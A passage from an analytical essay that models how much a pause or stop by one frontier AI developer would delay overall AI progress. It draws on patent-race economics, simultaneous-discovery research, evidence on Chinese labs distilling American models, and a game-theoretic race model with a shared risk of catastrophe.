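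Loury also let firms choose how much to spend, and found that each spends less when it has more rivals. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed one assumption, so that firms keep paying for research until one of them succeeds, and found that each spends more when it has more rivals. With spending held fixed, both models give the formulas above.

The results for a permanent stop are only as accurate as the estimate of W. If "breakthrough" means a new best model, W is short, since no model after GPT-4 has led for much more than three months. With W at three months, losing one of five developers delays the next breakthrough by about three weeks. A W of a year or more fits rarer advances better, such as the first reasoning models. The delay also adds up over successive breakthroughs. If each has an expected wait of 12 months with five developers, the third would be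 expected nine months later with four, provided that all of them can start on the next breakthrough as soon as the last is made.

### A short pause in the random model

Now suppose the developer with share s pauses for d months and then resumes. During the pause the others have a total rate of (1 − s)/W, so the chance that none of them succeeds before the pause ends is e^(−(1 − s)d/W). From this one can work out M, the average number of months of the pause that go by without a breakthrough:

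M = W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)d/W))

In each of those months, the world misses the s/W chance that the paused developer would have succeeded. A success would have saved W further months of waiting on average. Multiplying s/W by W and by M gives s × M, so

expected delay = W × s/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)d/W))

When the pause is short compared with W, a breakthrough during it is unlikely, so M is almost equal to d and the delay is close to s × d. For example, if one of five equal developers pauses, a fifth of the work stops, and the delay is about a fifth of the length of the pause. When the pause is very long, the exponential term approaches zero and the formula becomes the one for a permanent stop.

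W is hard to know, but it barely affects the estimate for a short pause, which depends mainly on the developer's share. When one of five developers pauses for a month and a half, the delay is about 8 days if W is six months and about 9 days if W is three years.

### Why the two answers differ

If a developer with a two-month lead pauses for a month and a half, the steady model gives a delay of a month and a half, while the random model gives nine days if there are five equal developers. If a follower pauses for the same time, the steady model gives no delay and the random model still gives nine days. The results differ because only the leader's work moves the frontier in the steady model, until another developer passes it, while the random model counts every developer's work in proportion to its chance of success.

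For a permanent stop, the random model can instead give the longer delay. If Anthropic had stopped for good in early December 2026, the steady model would give a delay of a month or less, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind were so close. With the three treated as equals and a 12-month wait, the random model gives a delay of six months. The rule that a leader can delay the frontier by no more than its lead holds only in the steady model.

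The two models also treat past work in opposite ways. In the steady model a developer's position is the sum of all it has done. In the random model a company that has worked on a problem for three years has the same chance next month as an equally funded one that started yesterday. Economists call this property memorylessness, and Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, criticised patent-race models for relying on it. In his alternative, a firm's rate of success is

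rate = λ × current effort + γ × (accumulated knowledge)^ψ

where λ and γ measure how much current effort and accumulated knowledge matter, and ψ sets how quickly the benefit of more knowledge rises. Knowledge grows with effort and fades over time, for instance when experienced staff leave. With γ at zero, this is the random model again.

With γ above zero, a pause has two effects that the simple formula misses. The company may still succeed while paused, because its earlier work still contributes. Doraszelski compares this to research with bacterial cultures, where cultures started earlier keep growing. But when the company restarts, it has less knowledge than it would have had without the pause, so its chances of success stay lower for a while. The balance between the two effects depends on how much of the work actually stops.

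Some economists split the race into stages that a firm must finish in order, each with a random duration. If a developer needs k equal stages and expects to take 12 months in all, the typical error in that forecast (its standard deviation) is 12/√k months. That is 12 months for one stage, four for nine stages and one for 144. A single stage gives the random model, and adding stages moves it gradually toward the steady one. The importance of a lead depends on its size relative to this uncertainty. A two-month lead is a weak guide to who will be first if each developer's finishing date is uncertain by a year, but it nearly settles the order if the dates are uncertain by two weeks.

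The evidence is mixed on whether AI progress is steady or irregular. Since April 2024 the frontier has appeared to rise steadily, by about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index. But many developers' irregular successes can also combine into a smooth trend. Individual developers' records are much less even, with sudden jumps by Meta and Google in 2026. Part of this unevenness comes only from the timing of releases, since a company's internal models improve between launches.

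The steady model probably suits scaling up known methods, where a company can plan the chips, data and engineering in advance. The random model suits the search for a new kind of method, such as the ones that opened each of Cloutier and colleagues' eras. Frontier developers do both at once, so for a short pause by a leader the two results are best read as a range, which is 9 to 46 days in the example above. A company could narrow the range by checking its own records for how often its projects finish on schedule and how much of its recent progress came from bigger training runs.

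### Would somebody else have found it?

Both models assume that another developer can do whatever the slowed one would have done. Research on simultaneous discovery tests that assumption. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. At least six men claimed to have independently thought of running a railway on electricity. Given railways and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly, 2010).

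The sociologist Robert Merton later collected over 260 cases of multiple discovery and argued that discoveries with a single discoverer need explaining. But Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He warned that if funders kept cutting the number of researchers on a problem, its solution "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a given period. The same happens in the random model as N falls. He also thought a scientific genius was equivalent to many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them, so a genius has a large s in the random model.

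Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of examples can't show how common simultaneous discovery is, so he looked for studies with a complete set of cases. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that someone else reaches the result first on about 2.5% of research projects. In structural biology, independent teams worked out closely related structures for 2.9% of proteins. US patent disputes suggest a rate of only 0.02% for inventions.

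Clancy then asked what would happen if the discoverer gave up. If others have a 2% to 3% chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is between 0.97^20 and 0.98^20, or 54% to 67%. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%. He thinks the higher rate is plausible for ideas that people can see will be important, because such ideas attract more researchers. For example, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most likely to remain unpublished.

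The AI figures above assume much faster rediscovery than this. With five equal developers and a 12-month wait, the four that carry on have a 55% chance of success each year, compared with 10% for Clancy's important papers. Some evidence supports a high rate for major technology. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found more than one independent description or attempt for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. Lemley (2011) argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant new technologies had two or more independent inventors at nearly the same time. By Potter's figures, that claim is too strong, because he found no second success or near-success for more than 60% of the inventions. His count also depends on many judgements about which inventors knew of each other's work.

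Advanced AI resembles the important ideas more than the average paper, because several rich companies are pursuing it openly and can reach the same level of capability with different techniques. A particular technique is less replaceable. If the slowed company is the only one exploring an approach that others consider unpromising, stopping it could delay that approach by many years. Quick imitation is weak evidence of how soon a company would have succeeded alone. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in 4.3 months, but by then it knew that such a model was possible.

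*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) points to a further problem with using one average value of N. Li and colleagues took 12,564 influential papers and counted as multiples those that displaced the same earlier work. If discoveries came independently and at similar rates, the number of discoverers per breakthrough would cluster around the average in a Poisson distribution. Instead, they found a long tail, with a few breakthroughs having very many discoverers. Their definition of a multiple is loose, but the same pattern appeared in Merton's cases and two other collections.

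The average delay is longer when developers are spread unevenly across breakthroughs. Suppose eight developers are pursuing half of the coming breakthroughs and only two are pursuing the other half, and each developer has an expected wait of 12 months. Stopping one developer then causes an average delay of 6.9 months, because the breakthroughs with only two pursuers are delayed by a year. Using the average of five developers per breakthrough would give a delay of only three months. Counting every company near the frontier can therefore understate the delay if only some of them are working on the breakthrough that matters.

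### When everyone waits for the same chips

The random model also assumes that developers succeed independently of one another, but they often don't. One reason, according to Lemley, is that a shortage that holds everyone back can ease for everyone at once. For example, if batteries suddenly become much cheaper and longer-lasting, many inventors will build portable versions of the same devices. AI developers similarly depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips, and on electricity and new data centres. If the next advance needs a new generation of chips, no developer can achieve the advance before the chips arrive, and several may achieve it soon afterwards.

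To include this in the random model, split the expected wait W into a shared part C, when everyone is waiting for chips, and a race that starts when they arrive. Stopping one of N equal developers for good lengthens only the race:

delay = (W − C)/(N − 1)

If nine of the 12 months are shared, losing one of two developers delays the frontier by three months instead of 12, and losing one of five delays it by about three weeks instead of three months. A pause of a month and a half during the shared wait for chips causes no delay if the company is ready when they arrive. If the same pause begins on the day the chips arrive, it delays the frontier by about a week when there are five developers.

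A shared bottleneck also changes the steady model by erasing the leader's advantage. Suppose A is three months ahead of B, but neither can go beyond a certain level until new chips arrive in four months. A reaches that level first and waits, and B catches up before the chips arrive. Both then start from the same point, so stopping A doesn't delay the next advance, even though A's measured lead was three months.

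Scarce chips can also reduce the delay because other developers may get the ones that the slowed company no longer uses. If a fraction r of its contribution moves to them, the expected wait becomes W/(1 − s(1 − r)). With five equal developers and a 12-month wait, a permanent stop by one of them causes a delay of 3 months if none of its contribution moves, 1.3 months if half moves, and no delay if all of it moves. SpaceX already rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so such transfers are practical. They are more likely after a long stop than during a pause of a few weeks, when the company would probably keep its chips for the restart.

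Other shared causes, such as the next breakthrough being easy or hard for everyone, leave the average delay unchanged. If the expected wait is equally likely to be six months or 18, stopping one of five developers for good delays the breakthrough by either 1.5 or 4.5 months, which still averages three. A shared cause shortens the delay if it fixes the date when everybody can start, but not if it only makes the work slower for all of them.

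## When rivals depend on the developer that is slowed

The delay formulas assume that when one developer stops, every other developer continues at its old speed. Some could not, because part of their progress comes from the developer ahead of them, an effect economists call a spillover. If that developer slows down, its followers may slow down too, in which case formulas that treat them as independent underestimate the delay.

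The essay *America First*, written shortly after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, points out that some people in the American debate make two claims that are in tension. They warn that China might overtake the United States if American companies slowed down, but they also say that Chinese models progress by copying American ones. If Chinese progress depends on American models, slowing American developers might slow everyone, though the essay acknowledges that this is speculation.

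In a December LessWrong post, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The American-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models as tools. They think the important figure is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which today's lag doesn't show. They are considering a joint American slowdown, but the same division works for a single company and its followers in any country.

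### How progress passes between developers

When a developer publishes a method, its rivals can use it without repeating the failed experiments behind it. But papers appear some time after the research, and rivals need more time to build a method into their next model. Suppose each step takes three months. If the leader stopped research for six months, its rivals would be unaffected until the pause ended, and would then go without new ideas from the leader for the next six months. Leaders also use ideas from their rivals. According to *America First*, Chinese labs pioneered several techniques that are now central to American models.

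Rivals also learn from released models by testing what they do well and seeing what customers will pay for. They lose this source of information when the next expected release doesn't appear, which at the 2026 pace of releases means within a few months. A company that stops training can keep releasing models for a while if it has finished ones in reserve. A company that only holds back its releases, as Anthropic did with Mythos, denies rivals this information without slowing its own research.

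Distillation gives followers more direct help. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, describes four uses of a stronger model's outputs: creating new training data, extracting written-out reasoning, removing errors from existing data, and grading a weaker model's attempts at hard problems so that it learns from the successful ones. The follower gains less as it approaches the stronger model's level. If the stronger model's developer stops training but keeps selling its current model, a follower four months behind can probably learn from it at nearly full speed for about four months. Blocking the follower's access would slow it much sooner.

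Employees who move to a rival take unpublished knowledge with them, including what didn't work. During a pause, staff learn less that is new, but what they already know stays useful for some time. If the pause makes more of them leave, as Karnofsky's remark about easier recruitment implies, then through hiring it could speed rivals up at first and slow them only later.

Finally, a leader shows rivals that something is possible, as OpenAI did for DeepSeek with its first reasoning model. A pause postpones the leader's next demonstration but doesn't undo earlier ones, so rivals may be unaffected for a year and then slowed greatly if nobody else was willing to fund the approach. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, one commenter doubted that any other company would have kept scaling up language models for many years if OpenAI had not done so.

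Apart from a block on access, most of these losses take months to affect rivals, so a six-week pause would end before many rivals were affected.

### The evidence on distillation

There is more public evidence of distillation than of the other spillovers, partly because American companies have a commercial interest in exposing it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it doesn't sell in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

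The reported numbers then rose quickly. Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from a Washington think tank. In September Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

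That month the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and wrote that it significantly shortened their development times.

Chinese sources confirm that distilling US models is common, but not that it is decisive. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller models. A former Alibaba engineer said the practice appeals to a company short of chips because it can pay once for an expensive answer and reuse it many times in training. A US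 official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The volume of copied text doesn't settle the dispute. CNAS cites an estimate that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A third of that would be about 8 to 21 times the estimated 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used to train DeepSeek's R1, though CNAS describes it as larger "by orders of magnitude". DeepSeek also made less than 1% of the exchanges. If they were of average length, they contained about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 training set. DeepSeek may have used other American models or accounts that Anthropic never found, but the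 recorded exchanges with Claude can't explain much of its progress.

A direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the Chinese developers' models nor their data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming than on abstract puzzles. This may be because those skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies with limited chips put useful skills first.

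The history of the gap is just as ambiguous. SCSP estimates that the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2023, three points behind in January 2025 and nine behind that November. The gap tripled in a year when, according to the American agencies, the copying campaigns were already under way. American companies may have advanced faster that year, but distillation evidently didn't guarantee a constant lag. SCSP also warns against inferring a cause from the earlier narrowing.

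### What happens when followers lose access

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began blocking distillation more effectively, which partly tested how much distillation mattered. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. According to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it missed that date partly because of the new safeguards. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that losing all access for distillation would increase their lag to nine months, from roughly three to six, The News International reported.

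The DeepSeek estimate could mean two things. If, without the leaders' outputs, DeepSeek's lag rose to nine months and stayed there, it would still be improving as fast as they were, and distillation would affect only how far behind it was. If the lag passed nine months and kept growing, DeepSeek on its own would be improving more slowly than the leaders. A long pause by the developer whose outputs it distills would permanently slow DeepSeek only in the second case.

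Chip restrictions have also threatened delays over the same period, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the blocks. Since 19 November, a US rule has required Chinese companies to get licences to use large clusters of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The threshold is roughly 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The News International, which also reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. If each release still brought the same amount of improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed or less.

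But that forecast is about chips, and an American company that paused would not take any chips away from Moonshot. It might even free some for others to rent. Evidence from export controls therefore can't show how much Chinese developers would slow if an American developer did. Evidence from blocked distillation is more relevant, but it too can overstate the effect, because a company that pauses training usually leaves its existing models on sale, and rivals can still distill those.

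### Copying quickly and being able to lead

A developer can be very fast at reproducing what others have done and still be unable to go further alone, so its lag shows only how quickly it follows. *America First* notes that Chinese labs may be racing to keep up without being able to take over if American progress slowed. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. In a November 2024 paper that Reuters reviewed, they cautioned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

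Epoch AI found that American companies made every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, so Chinese developers haven't shown that they can lead. This doesn't prove that they can't, because they had far fewer advanced chips, and a company that always has a stronger model to learn from has little reason to find out how fast it could progress without one.

There is good evidence that Chinese labs innovate. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan described their work on saving computing power by running models with less precise numbers. Moonshot, for example, built Kimi K2 Thinking to run with four-bit numbers. American labs pursue the same savings, but Chan thought the work was much more central in China, largely because chips are scarce there. In November, before finishing its delayed flagship, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers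 in a model). According to The Business Times, the company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

Most of these innovations reduce the cost of reaching a given level of capability. That would help a developer lead if it spent the savings on a larger model, but none of them produced a new kind of capability as o1 did. The most impressive Chinese result, Kimi K3, is also disputed. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reported a White House official's allegation that Moonshot had used banned chips and distilled American models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

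It seems reasonable to count each of the strongest Chinese developers as a fraction of an independent developer. The exact fraction is unknown, and it can change the estimated delay a good deal.

### Five developers, of which two are independent

Suppose five developers are near the frontier. A leads, B works independently, and C, D and E stay four months behind A because they learn from it.

In the random model, where any developer can make the next breakthrough, take an expected wait of 12 months. If all five were equal and independent, A could delay the breakthrough by three months on average by stopping for good. If C, D and E can only copy, A and B are each equally likely to be first, and without A the expected wait doubles to 24 months. The delay is then 12 months, four times the estimate based on five developers. (The original wait stays at 12 months in both cases because it describes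 how often breakthroughs happen, whoever makes them.)

Followers may make some breakthroughs of their own. If each has a fraction q of an independent developer's chance of making one, the five developers are equivalent to 2 + 3q independent developers, and stopping A for good causes a delay of 12/(1 + 3q) months.

| Each follower's chance, relative to B's | Equivalent number of developers | Delay if A stops for good | Delay if A pauses for 1.5 months |
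|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12 months | 22 days |
| A quarter | 2.75 | 6.9 months | 16 days |
| Half | 3.5 | 4.8 months | 12 days |
| Equal | 5 | 3 months | 9 days |

Even a little originality among the followers greatly shortens the delay from a permanent stop. If each has a quarter of B's chance, the delay falls by more than 40%. The reduction is smaller for a short pause, but it begins on the first day because it depends on what the followers could do alone, not on any loss of help.

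In the steady model, every developer advances at a predictable speed. Suppose A stops for a year, with C, D and E four months behind it and B eight months behind. If C, D and E are independent of A, they pass it after four months, so the frontier is delayed by four months. If they depend on A and can't go past it, the frontier stays where it is until B arrives, and the delay is eight months. If B is instead only one month behind, the delay is one month whether or not the other three are independent.

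That was roughly the situation in early December 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were within about a month of Anthropic, and Moonshot was about three months behind. In the steady model, Moonshot's dependence on American companies therefore did not affect how long Anthropic could delay the frontier by slowing down alone. It would have mattered a great deal if Moonshot had been Anthropic's only close rival.

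Between pure copying and full independence, a rival might keep its normal speed until it reached the level where A stopped, then continue at a fraction v of that speed. If the rival is L months behind, and A would have reached some further capability m months after the day it stopped, the rival reaches that capability late by

delay = L + m × (1 − v)/v

provided that A is still stopped. For a capability six months ahead, C would be ten months late at half speed, so B would get there first. At 80% speed C would be only 5.5 months late and would beat B by two and a half months.

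The formula also applies to leading companies, which borrow from one another. Slowing a leader can delay the frontier by more than its lead if its rivals depend on it. Suppose Anthropic had stopped for good with a one-month lead, and OpenAI and Google had then advanced at 90% of their normal speed once they reached its level. A capability that Anthropic would otherwise have reached a year later would have arrived 2.3 months late. The 90% figure is only an illustration, but even a fairly small dependence can double a one-month delay.

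### If followers can switch

When several developers are near the frontier, a follower can replace one source with another. The NSA, CISA and FBI found that Chinese companies were drawing on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the models of four American developers. According to the agencies, these companies spread their requests over many providers and have software that automatically changes route when one is blocked. MiniMax switched to a newer Claude model in 24 hours, which shows how fast a campaign can change its target, at least among one developer's models.

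In the example, suppose that after A stops, C, D and E begin to follow B, again at four months' distance. They then reach each new capability one month later than they otherwise would have if B was one month behind A, and eight months later if B was eight months behind. So when two leaders are close together, slowing one hardly delays the followers, even if they relied on its help.

After switching, the followers still depend on the leader. They remain four months behind whichever developer leads, and B still determines when the frontier is reached. The objection is right that followers would keep most of their speed, but only B could replace A at the front.

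Followers who lost Claude might quickly find a general replacement but still fall behind in agentic reasoning, tool use and programming. Anthropic found that the campaigns against it concentrated on these abilities, which most distinguished Claude from other models. Switching may be harder if the other American companies tighten their blocks too. However, a block by American companies wouldn't remove abilities that had already spread. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an ability from an American model, other Chinese developers can freely distil it from that developer's model.

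### When the paused leader starts again

A company that has paused can in turn learn from its rivals, and it may have more and better chips when it resumes, so it may make up some of the progress it lost. AI Impacts uses the term "overhang" for a situation in which leading companies could quickly raise their models' capabilities and lack only the permission or the wish to do so.

AI Impacts suggests judging how much lost progress a paused company could recover by imagining a training run the size of GPT-4's in 2018, five years early. If the model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, computing power matters most, and a paused company could catch up by buying more of it. If the model would have been much weaker, most of the progress came from methods and experience. The company could take the methods from its rivals' papers, but it would have to gain the experience itself.

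Suppose A pauses for a year when B is eight months behind. If A resumes at its old speed, B keeps its four-month lead and the frontier stays eight months behind its original schedule. If A instead makes up half of the lost year in the six months after restarting, it overtakes B after four months, and by the end of the six months the frontier is only six months behind schedule. But A has made a year's progress in half a year, so people have had less time to study each new level of capability.

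This kind of rush happens only if development restarts suddenly. If a government limits the size of training runs and raises the limit gradually, companies can't put everything they have accumulated to use at once. AI Impacts adds that slowdowns don't cause this problem if they make computing power more expensive or stop ideas from spreading.

The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, in the 2023 debate about pausing AI, proposed four variables for judging whether a slowdown improves safety:

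- the time until someone deploys a critical system, meaning one that would cause an existential catastrophe if its goals were wrong, or could be used to prevent one if they were right
- the length of "crunch time", the period just before deployment when developers already have systems close to that level
- how careful the developers of critical systems are
- how willing developers are to coordinate instead of racing

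He thought time was most valuable during crunch time, when researchers can study nearly critical systems and a company is better placed to spend time making its own system safe. A pause followed by rapid catch-up can therefore help by delaying critical systems but hurt by making developers move faster through the last levels before them.

Stein-Perlman thought it would be bad for a careful leading lab to slow down alone at that time. He expected this to cause only a slight delay, after which the lab would have lost its influence and could no longer use its lead to extend crunch time. Assuming a slight delay is reasonable if several independent developers are close behind, but not if the close rivals are followers and the next independent developer is many months back.

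His verdict also depended on his belief that crunch time had not begun in 2023. He expected nearly dangerous capabilities to appear about a year before it did. Others in the debate thought it had already begun, and one asked what signs would settle the question. If Amodei is right that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, crunch time is at least much closer than it was in 2023, and a leader has less reason to save its lead for later.

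## How rivals react, and how their number matters

A rival that needs no help from the slowed company may still change its speed. It might speed up to win the customers and recruits that the slowed company is losing, as Karnofsky expected of Anthropic's competitors, or it might slow down because the race is less close.

Even a small reaction matters in the steady model. Suppose B is L months behind A on the day A stops for good, and from then on B works at v times its old speed. If A would have reached some capability m months later, B still has L + m months of work to do at its old speed, so

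delay = (L + m)/v − m

When A leads B by three months and is a year away from a capability, the delay is three months if B doesn't react, 1.6 months if B works 10% faster and 4.7 months if B works 10% slower. B would cancel the delay by working 25% faster. If several rivals are equally close behind A, the delay depends on the fastest of them, so one rival speeding up can shorten it even if three others slow down.

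In the random model, every rival's reaction affects the delay, and rivals can make up for a lost developer more easily when there are more of them. After one of N equal developers stops for good, the others cancel the delay if each raises its rate of success by a fraction 1/(N − 1). With two developers, the remaining one would have to double its rate. With five, each remaining developer would have to raise its rate by 25%, and with eight, by 14%.

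Economists' models differ on how firms react when a rival drops out. In Loury's patent race the remaining firms would spend more, while in Lee and Wilde's version they would spend less. Unlike either of these, models of AI races include a possible catastrophe that would harm every competitor.

### A race with a shared danger

Gan's worked example of partial catch-up covered one company's progress from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. In the full model, N labs go through this same "takeoff period". Each lab chooses x, the share of its computing power that goes to capability research, and keeps it fixed for the whole period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The date a lab finishes, T, is earlier if its x is higher.

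A catastrophe, in which people lose control of an AI system, would destroy every lab's business, whichever lab caused it. Part of the danger comes from having a powerful model at all and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both parts and grows with time. A slower lab therefore spends more months exposed to danger but knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. With Gan's baseline numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure, so going slower is safer.

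A lab's cumulative hazard, H, is the total danger over its takeoff period. If all labs choose the same x, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Each of the N labs contributes H/N to the total hazard, so adding labs doesn't by itself make the industry more dangerous.

If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth Π. A lab's chance of winning is

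p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all labs)

where κ measures how much an early finish helps. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, so a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals would win 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were level.

Each lab tries to maximise its expected payoff,

e^(−total hazard) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where r is the monthly discount rate, set at 0.25%, by which money loses value the later it arrives. To see when a lab would accept one more month of delay, let V be the amount by which that month lowers H. Starting from equal labs, the month has three effects on a lab's payoff:

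1. It lowers the total danger by V/N, because the lab causes only one Nth of it.
2. It costs the lab r, because all its earnings arrive a month later.
3. It costs the lab κ(N − 1)π/N in lost chances of the prize. Here π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, Π/(Π + NB).

The lab accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs. Multiplying everything by N gives the condition

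V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the lab's hurdle, the smallest reduction in hazard that makes a month's delay worthwhile to it. Under a common rule, which binds every lab to the same speed, the hurdle is only r. The labs then take all of the danger into account, and since they finish together, none falls behind the others.

With three labs and a prize three times as large as B, π is one half. The racing hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, mostly because of the prize. This is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. If finishing early didn't help a lab win, the three labs would put only 0.33% of their computing power into research and take 55 months.

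### Two, three and four labs

An extra lab raises the hurdle because each lab becomes responsible for a smaller part of the danger and has one more rival to take the prize from. The table shows Gan's results with Π fixed at three times B.

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
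| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Four labs use all the computing power that isn't reserved for safety research, so a fifth lab can't make them faster. The takeoff period shortens most, by almost ten months, when the number of labs goes from two to three.

Stopping one of three labs would not delay the end of the takeoff period by those ten months. That figure comes from the two-lab race, which assumes that each lab causes half of the danger. If one of three labs stops, each of the two remaining labs still causes only a third. Gan calculates this case separately and finds a much weaker reaction.

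### When one of three labs nearly stops

Suppose one lab cuts research to 0.06% of its computing power, the level a common rule would require, and its two rivals then choose what is best for themselves. The rivals cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. If the lab cuts research only to 10%, its rivals cut theirs to 46% and the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule at 10%.

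In the model, rivals at 35% research finish in about 20 months instead of 18, so the near-stop delays the frontier by about two months. If the rivals didn't react, there would be no delay, because the three labs were level. Diminishing returns and new chips again keep the delay short.

Most of the fall in risk comes from one lab almost ceasing to add its third of the danger. Even if the rivals had stayed at 50%, the probability of catastrophe would have fallen to about 61%. The rivals' slower pace accounts for only about four of the 18 percentage points. Anyone who believes that the danger depends only on the first lab to finish should not count the other 14.

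### When rivals would speed up instead

For a small cut by one lab, Gan shows that the others also slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller than that. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three it is 3, with four 8 and with five 15. At Π/B = 3, the reaction therefore changes direction as the number of labs goes from two to four. With two labs the rival slows, with three nobody reacts to a small cut, and with four the others want to speed up.

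When one lab slows down, every other lab's chance of winning the prize rises, which has two opposite effects on the others' incentive to speed up. Speed changes a lab's chance of winning most when that chance is near one half, so a lab that is unlikely to win gains more from going faster as its chances improve. But a lab with better chances also has more to lose in a catastrophe. When Π is three times B, speed is most attractive to a lab with a one-in-three chance of winning.

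Two equal labs each have one chance in two, so when one slows, the other's chance rises further above one third and it slows too. Four equal labs each have one chance in four, so when one slows, the others' chances rise toward one third and they speed up. Three equal labs each start at exactly one third, so they don't react to a small change. But if one of the three nearly stops, each of the others has almost one chance in two, and they slow from 50% to 35%.

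In the four-lab case, labs already use 95% of their computing power for research, so they have no room to speed up. Real companies do have room. OpenAI, for example, used about half its computing power to serve customers in 2025. The reaction also depends on the size of the prize. If Π were ten times B, four labs would slow down after a small cut and five would speed up. Nobody knows the ratio for real AI companies, so nobody can use the condition to predict how Google would react to a slowdown at Anthropic. But the condition does imply that the claims that rivals "would only go faster" and that they "would feel less pressure" can both be true, for different numbers of rivals.

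### How much the results depend on the assumptions

The figures in the row for three labs are mostly inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing labs would spend 50% on research. Gan then used these inputs to calculate the remaining results, which are for other numbers of labs, a single restrained lab and the common rule.

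These results are sensitive to κ, which measures how much a head start matters. If a head start mattered half as much, three labs would use 8% of their computing power for research, take 29.4 months and face a 49% probability of catastrophe, slightly lower than the probability for two labs in the baseline. If it mattered twice as much, three labs would race like four labs in the baseline. Nobody has measured κ, and getting it wrong by a factor of two has about the same effect as miscounting the labs by one.

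Slowing has less benefit if the danger is lower. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that probability is below about 12%, no value of κ leads three labs to choose 50% research, because they would go faster than that even without a prize. The same is true if the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

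Whether more labs make each lab race harder depends on how the danger is divided among them. Gan also considers the case where each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, however many others there are. The hurdle is then about 7.5% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. As the number rises beyond three, each lab has slightly less reason to hurry. The total danger still rises with every added lab up to five, the largest number in the calculation, because it has more sources.

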